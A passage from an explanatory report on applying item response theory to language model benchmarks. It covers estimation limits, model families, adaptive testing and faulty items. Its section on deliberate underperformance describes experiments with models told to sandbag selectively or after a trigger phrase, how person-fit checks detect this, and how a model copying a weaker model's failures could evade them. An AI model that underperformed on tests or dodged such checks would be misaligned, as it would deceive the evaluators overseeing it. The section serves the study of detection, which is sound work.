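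Analysts limit this problem with regularisation, which pulls estimates away from extreme values unless the data strongly support them. To see how much this helped, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves and estimated the item properties separately in each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and calculated how much of that discrimination remained in the other. The table shows averages over ten random splits for two collections of harmful requests.

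| Benchmark | Without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Without regularisation, a short test built from the 25 AdvBench items that seemed to discriminate best would have had barely a quarter of the expected discrimination. With regularisation, the items that seemed best lost less, but still a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination. Part of this improvement is automatic, because regularisation pulls the estimates from both halves of the data toward the same typical values.

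Adding abilities makes the data shortage worse. When the researchers fitted multidimensional IRT to the 134 models with complete scores, they had to estimate up to about 25,000 parameters. One ability was clearly too few, but whether two or three were best depended on which criterion they used.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, had the same difficulty with 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. They hid a fifth of the answers, predicted them from the rest, and measured the error by log-loss (lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69). The best single-ability version scored 0.32. Versions with two to ten abilities all scored about 0.28, so there was almost no reason to prefer one of these numbers of abilities over another. A version with three abilities fixed in advance scored best, at 0.26. Its abilities were for handling direct requests,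 requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material. With so few models, a sensible hypothesis about which items belong together led to better predictions than a free search for factors.

### Models from the same family

As on the Open LLM Leaderboard, related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Four developers (Alibaba, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Google) made 88 of the 192 models in the Fonseca Rivera study. Some models from different developers are also related, since Nous Research and NVIDIA contributed models built on Meta's Llama. In the HarmBench audit, 21 of the 81 models came from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic. Stewart and colleagues warn that models with a shared training pipeline are not independent examinees.

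In simulations for *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in the item estimates fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it took four times as many. Those simulated models were independent. For models that resemble one another, survey statisticians have a rough correction:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family, and ρ (rho) is how similar results are within a family, from 0 to 1. Twenty models in four families of five count as 20 if ρ is 0, as about 7 if ρ is 0.5, and as only 4 if ρ is 1. The value of ρ depends on the skill. Five fine-tuned copies of one base model may differ a lot in following instructions but all lack the same piece of knowledge.

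### How many models it takes to support a prerequisite

Suppose 20 independent models have skill B, and all 20 also have skill A. Perhaps B needs A. Or perhaps some models with B lack A, and none of them happened to be among the 20. If a share p of all such models lacks A, the chance of seeing no exception among n models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

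p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Independent models with B, all of which have A | Share of such models that could still lack A (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

With 20 independent models, up to 14% of models with B could still lack A. If the 20 amount to only four independent families, the limit rises to 53%, so the evaluator can't conclude that most models with B have A. The limit applies only to models like those in the sample, because a new training method might produce B without A.

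The calculation assumes perfect tests. If the test for A is a single item with a slip of 0.10, about two of the 20 models will fail it despite having A, and the evaluator can't tell them from real exceptions. With three items and independent slips, a model that has A fails all three only one time in a thousand, so a model that fails all three but reliably passes B is strong evidence against A being a prerequisite for B. One confirmed exception refutes the claim that A is a prerequisite, which ordinary cases can support but never prove. Evaluators can therefore learn more from unusual models, such as narrow specialists or models from which developers have removed some knowledge, than from another general chatbot.

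When no model yet has a hazardous ability B, n is zero and the answers are compatible with any share from 0% to 100%, so evaluators can't test whether A is necessary for B. They can test whether A is necessary for a harmless ability that resembles B, but they then have to assume that B works the same way. They can check that assumption only once enough models have B, which is too late to warn about those models.

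### What adaptive testing saves

Adaptive testing, which picks each question to suit the model's estimated ability, reduces the number of answers that evaluators need from each model. The information that an item provides about ability is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. For an item with a = 1.5 and difficulty b = 1, this is 0.56 for a model at θ = 1 but only 0.024 for a model at θ = 4, which will almost certainly pass. It would take 23 such items to learn as much about the stronger model as one item reveals about the weaker one.

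Choosing items adaptively helps most when the test is very short. On three of the safety benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 items, random choice did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive testing to training checkpoints. They estimated item properties from the results of 102 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. They checked the results by using a model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. The predicted rank was wrong by an average of 20 places with ten random items and 10 places with ten adaptive items. With 500 items, the average error was 9.1 places for random items and 8.3 for adaptive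 items.

Much of this gain came from scoring the answers with IRT. Choosing questions adaptively mainly made scores fluctuate less between checkpoints, which would make it easier to tell when a skill appeared. The method also avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 known errors on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

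But adaptive testing needs item properties estimated from earlier models, and these estimates may not cover a stronger model's range. If all 102 calibration models failed an item, its difficulty is above their range by an unknown amount. A much stronger new model would quickly reach these items, which the test couldn't rank by difficulty. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimates regularly.

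Adaptive tests also leave out some of the most important questions for studying prerequisites. An adaptive test will rarely give a model at θ = 3 an item with a difficulty of −2, because the model will almost certainly pass. But failing several such items on one skill would be evidence that the model's advanced abilities don't need that skill. An evaluator who wants a skill profile should therefore give every model a fixed set of items for each skill and use adaptive testing only for the rest.

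### What probabilities add to right and wrong answers

For some models, the probability of each option on a multiple-choice test is available. Ordinary scoring gives a model a 1 whether its probability for the right answer is 51% or 99%. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* instead uses that probability as a score between 0 and 1, in a method called fractional-response IRT. The method can also include models for which the data only record whether each answer was right.

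In the simulations, adding 50 models with probabilities to 100 models without them improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models without them. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the simulated probabilities were, and the researchers chose that noise level rather than measuring it from real models. Adding right-or-wrong results to a group of models with probabilities at first made the item estimates worse, because the method gave noisy and precise scores equal weight.

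In real data, probability scores and right-or-wrong scores may not agree even on average. For 22 models, the researchers had MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard and right-or-wrong results from HELM. Ability estimates from the HELM results tended to be higher, since a model can get a question right without being certain of the answer. In an extreme case, a model that always gives the right option a probability of 60% has an average probability score of 0.6 but gets every question right. When the researchers counted only whether the most probable option was right, accuracy on the leaderboard came much closer to HELM's, although differences remained for individual models and subjects.

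Probabilities are hardest to get for the models that matter most for early warning. Some companies don't provide them. Reasoning models write at length before they answer, so an evaluator can't read off a single probability for the final answer. Having probabilities also doesn't increase the number of independent model families, so the limits in the table on prerequisites stay the same.

### Faulty and uninformative items

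Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for faulty questions by checking whether stronger models do at least as well as weaker ones. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest by overall performance and collected 20 answers from each model to each question. Their method flags a question when stronger models do worse than weaker ones by more than chance is likely to explain. For example, if the six models passed a question 2, 5, 9, 14, 3 and 1 times, the answer key might be wrong and the strongest models might be agreeing on the true answer.

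| Benchmark | Flagged using six Qwen3 models | Flagged using models from several families |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 58% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 32% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 25% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts) | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 9% | 28% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 8% | 7% |

These shares may include questions without errors, because a flag can also mean that a weaker model happens to specialise in the topic or that the scoring program failed. The researchers describe one case from each benchmark, including duplicate answer options, wrong answer keys and a question that didn't make clear whom or what it was about. In the MATH case, their own program had extracted the reference answer incorrectly.

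Extra answers from each model couldn't make up for missing models. Cutting the answers per model from 20 to 15 left 90–98% of the decisions about which questions to flag unchanged. Using only three of the six models, including the weakest and the strongest, lowered that share to as little as 66% on some benchmarks. The choice of models can also matter a lot, as the jump for GSM8K from 9% to 28% shows.

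A single faulty question can ruin a claim about prerequisites. If the answer key for an easy item on skill A is wrong, the strongest models will seem to lack A and will look like exceptions to the claim that more advanced skills require it.

Other questions are sound but don't separate the models. Of HELM Safety's four datasets on refusing harmful requests, Stewart and colleagues could analyse only HarmBench, because models passed 92–94% of items on the other three. Many of MMLU's high-school maths questions were too hard for the mostly older models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and 121 of the 270 had no measurable discrimination. These questions may be useful for stronger models, but even a large benchmark can contain little information about a particular group of models.

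### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test might also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One possible check is person-fit, which measures how improbable a test taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. Examiners use it to look for cheating and carelessness in people.

Take four items with a discrimination of 1.5 and difficulties of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Two models each pass two items, so both have an estimated ability of 0. A model with that ability has a 61% chance of passing exactly the two easy items, but only about one chance in 13,000 of passing exactly the two hard ones. A common measure of person-fit is

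l_z = (l − E) / SD,

where l is the logarithm of the pattern's probability, and E and SD are the average and standard deviation of l at that ability. The first pattern has an l_z of 0.7 and the second has one of −6.7.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on HarmBench. They told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible on every item, only in the model's weakest category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase. Extra caution raises a HarmBench score, so these models were hiding unsafe behaviour rather than ability. The researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

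| Where the model changed its behaviour | Runs that person-fit flagged |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| After a trigger phrase only | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Person-fit misses most uniform changes because the pattern of answers stays orderly. If a model with an ability of 2 answers every item as a model with an ability of 0 would, it still passes the easy items and fails the hard ones. The evaluator can notice the change only by comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one. On a 40-item test, this comparison caught 84% of the uniform runs. The two checks together caught 94–97% of the runs of each kind, but they must also wrongly flag at least 10% of ordinary models.

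At that false-alarm rate, most flags could be wrong. If 50 of 1,000 models underperform selectively, person-fit would flag about 45 of them and 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged models would be underperforming.

A low l_z can also have innocent causes. A model that lacks one skill will fail easy items that need it and pass harder ones that don't, so poor person-fit may only mean that a single ability is not enough to describe the model. A change from an earlier estimate is ambiguous too, because companies sometimes alter the model behind a service without changing its name. In the same study, one service's scores changed on 34% of the questions in a truthfulness test after two months, when the researchers expected about 2% to change by chance.

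Hiding a dangerous ability would be harder to detect than the behaviour in this experiment. The researchers used simple instructions and say that models trained to evade detection might go undetected. A model hiding an ability could copy the orderly failures of a weaker model, which person-fit mostly misses. A new model also has no earlier results to compare against, unless its developer tested checkpoints from before it could recognise a test.

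### Data for each aim

The amount of data that evaluators need depends on what they want to claim.

| Aim | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | Enough shared items to place all the models on one scale, and the same elicitation for each |
| Skill profiles | The result on every item; several items for each skill, with repeated answers; some models that lack each skill |
| Which skill appears first | The same items and elicitation at closely spaced checkpoints, from several training runs |
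| Whether one skill is necessary for another | Many independent models with the later skill, low-performing models that lack the earlier one, and training experiments |
| Early warning | Dated results from successive models, with records of compute, tools and refusals, followed by tests of the hazardous ability itself |

Low-performing models are easy to overlook because nobody would choose to use them, and Liu, Xu and Gu filtered out the weakest ones. Early checkpoints can serve as low-performing models if developers keep them.

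Evaluators need two sets of results, which differ in how they elicit the model's abilities. To compare models or follow a trend, they should hold the prompts, tools and token limits fixed, or they may credit the model with an improvement that came from a better tool. To find out whether a model has a hazardous ability, they should use the best tools and prompts they can find. An evaluator who records only the best result can't tell how much of next year's improvement comes from the model. Records should also distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

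Running a test produces most of this information, but developers often publish only the average score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing every answer in a common format, along with the exact input, the model's settings, any tools and the scores. Its accompanying collection, OpenEval, has 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 items. That is at most 15% of the possible pairs of models and items, and individual datasets cover between 11 and 252 models. Even a large collection can therefore have too few items answered by the same models to compare two particular skills.

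Publishing the questions lets future models train on them, and questions about weapons might help an attacker. Evaluators could publish the scores and a skill label for each question but keep the questions' text private. Outsiders could then estimate the models' abilities and look for exceptions to a proposed prerequisite, but they would have to trust the evaluators' judgment that the questions were sound.
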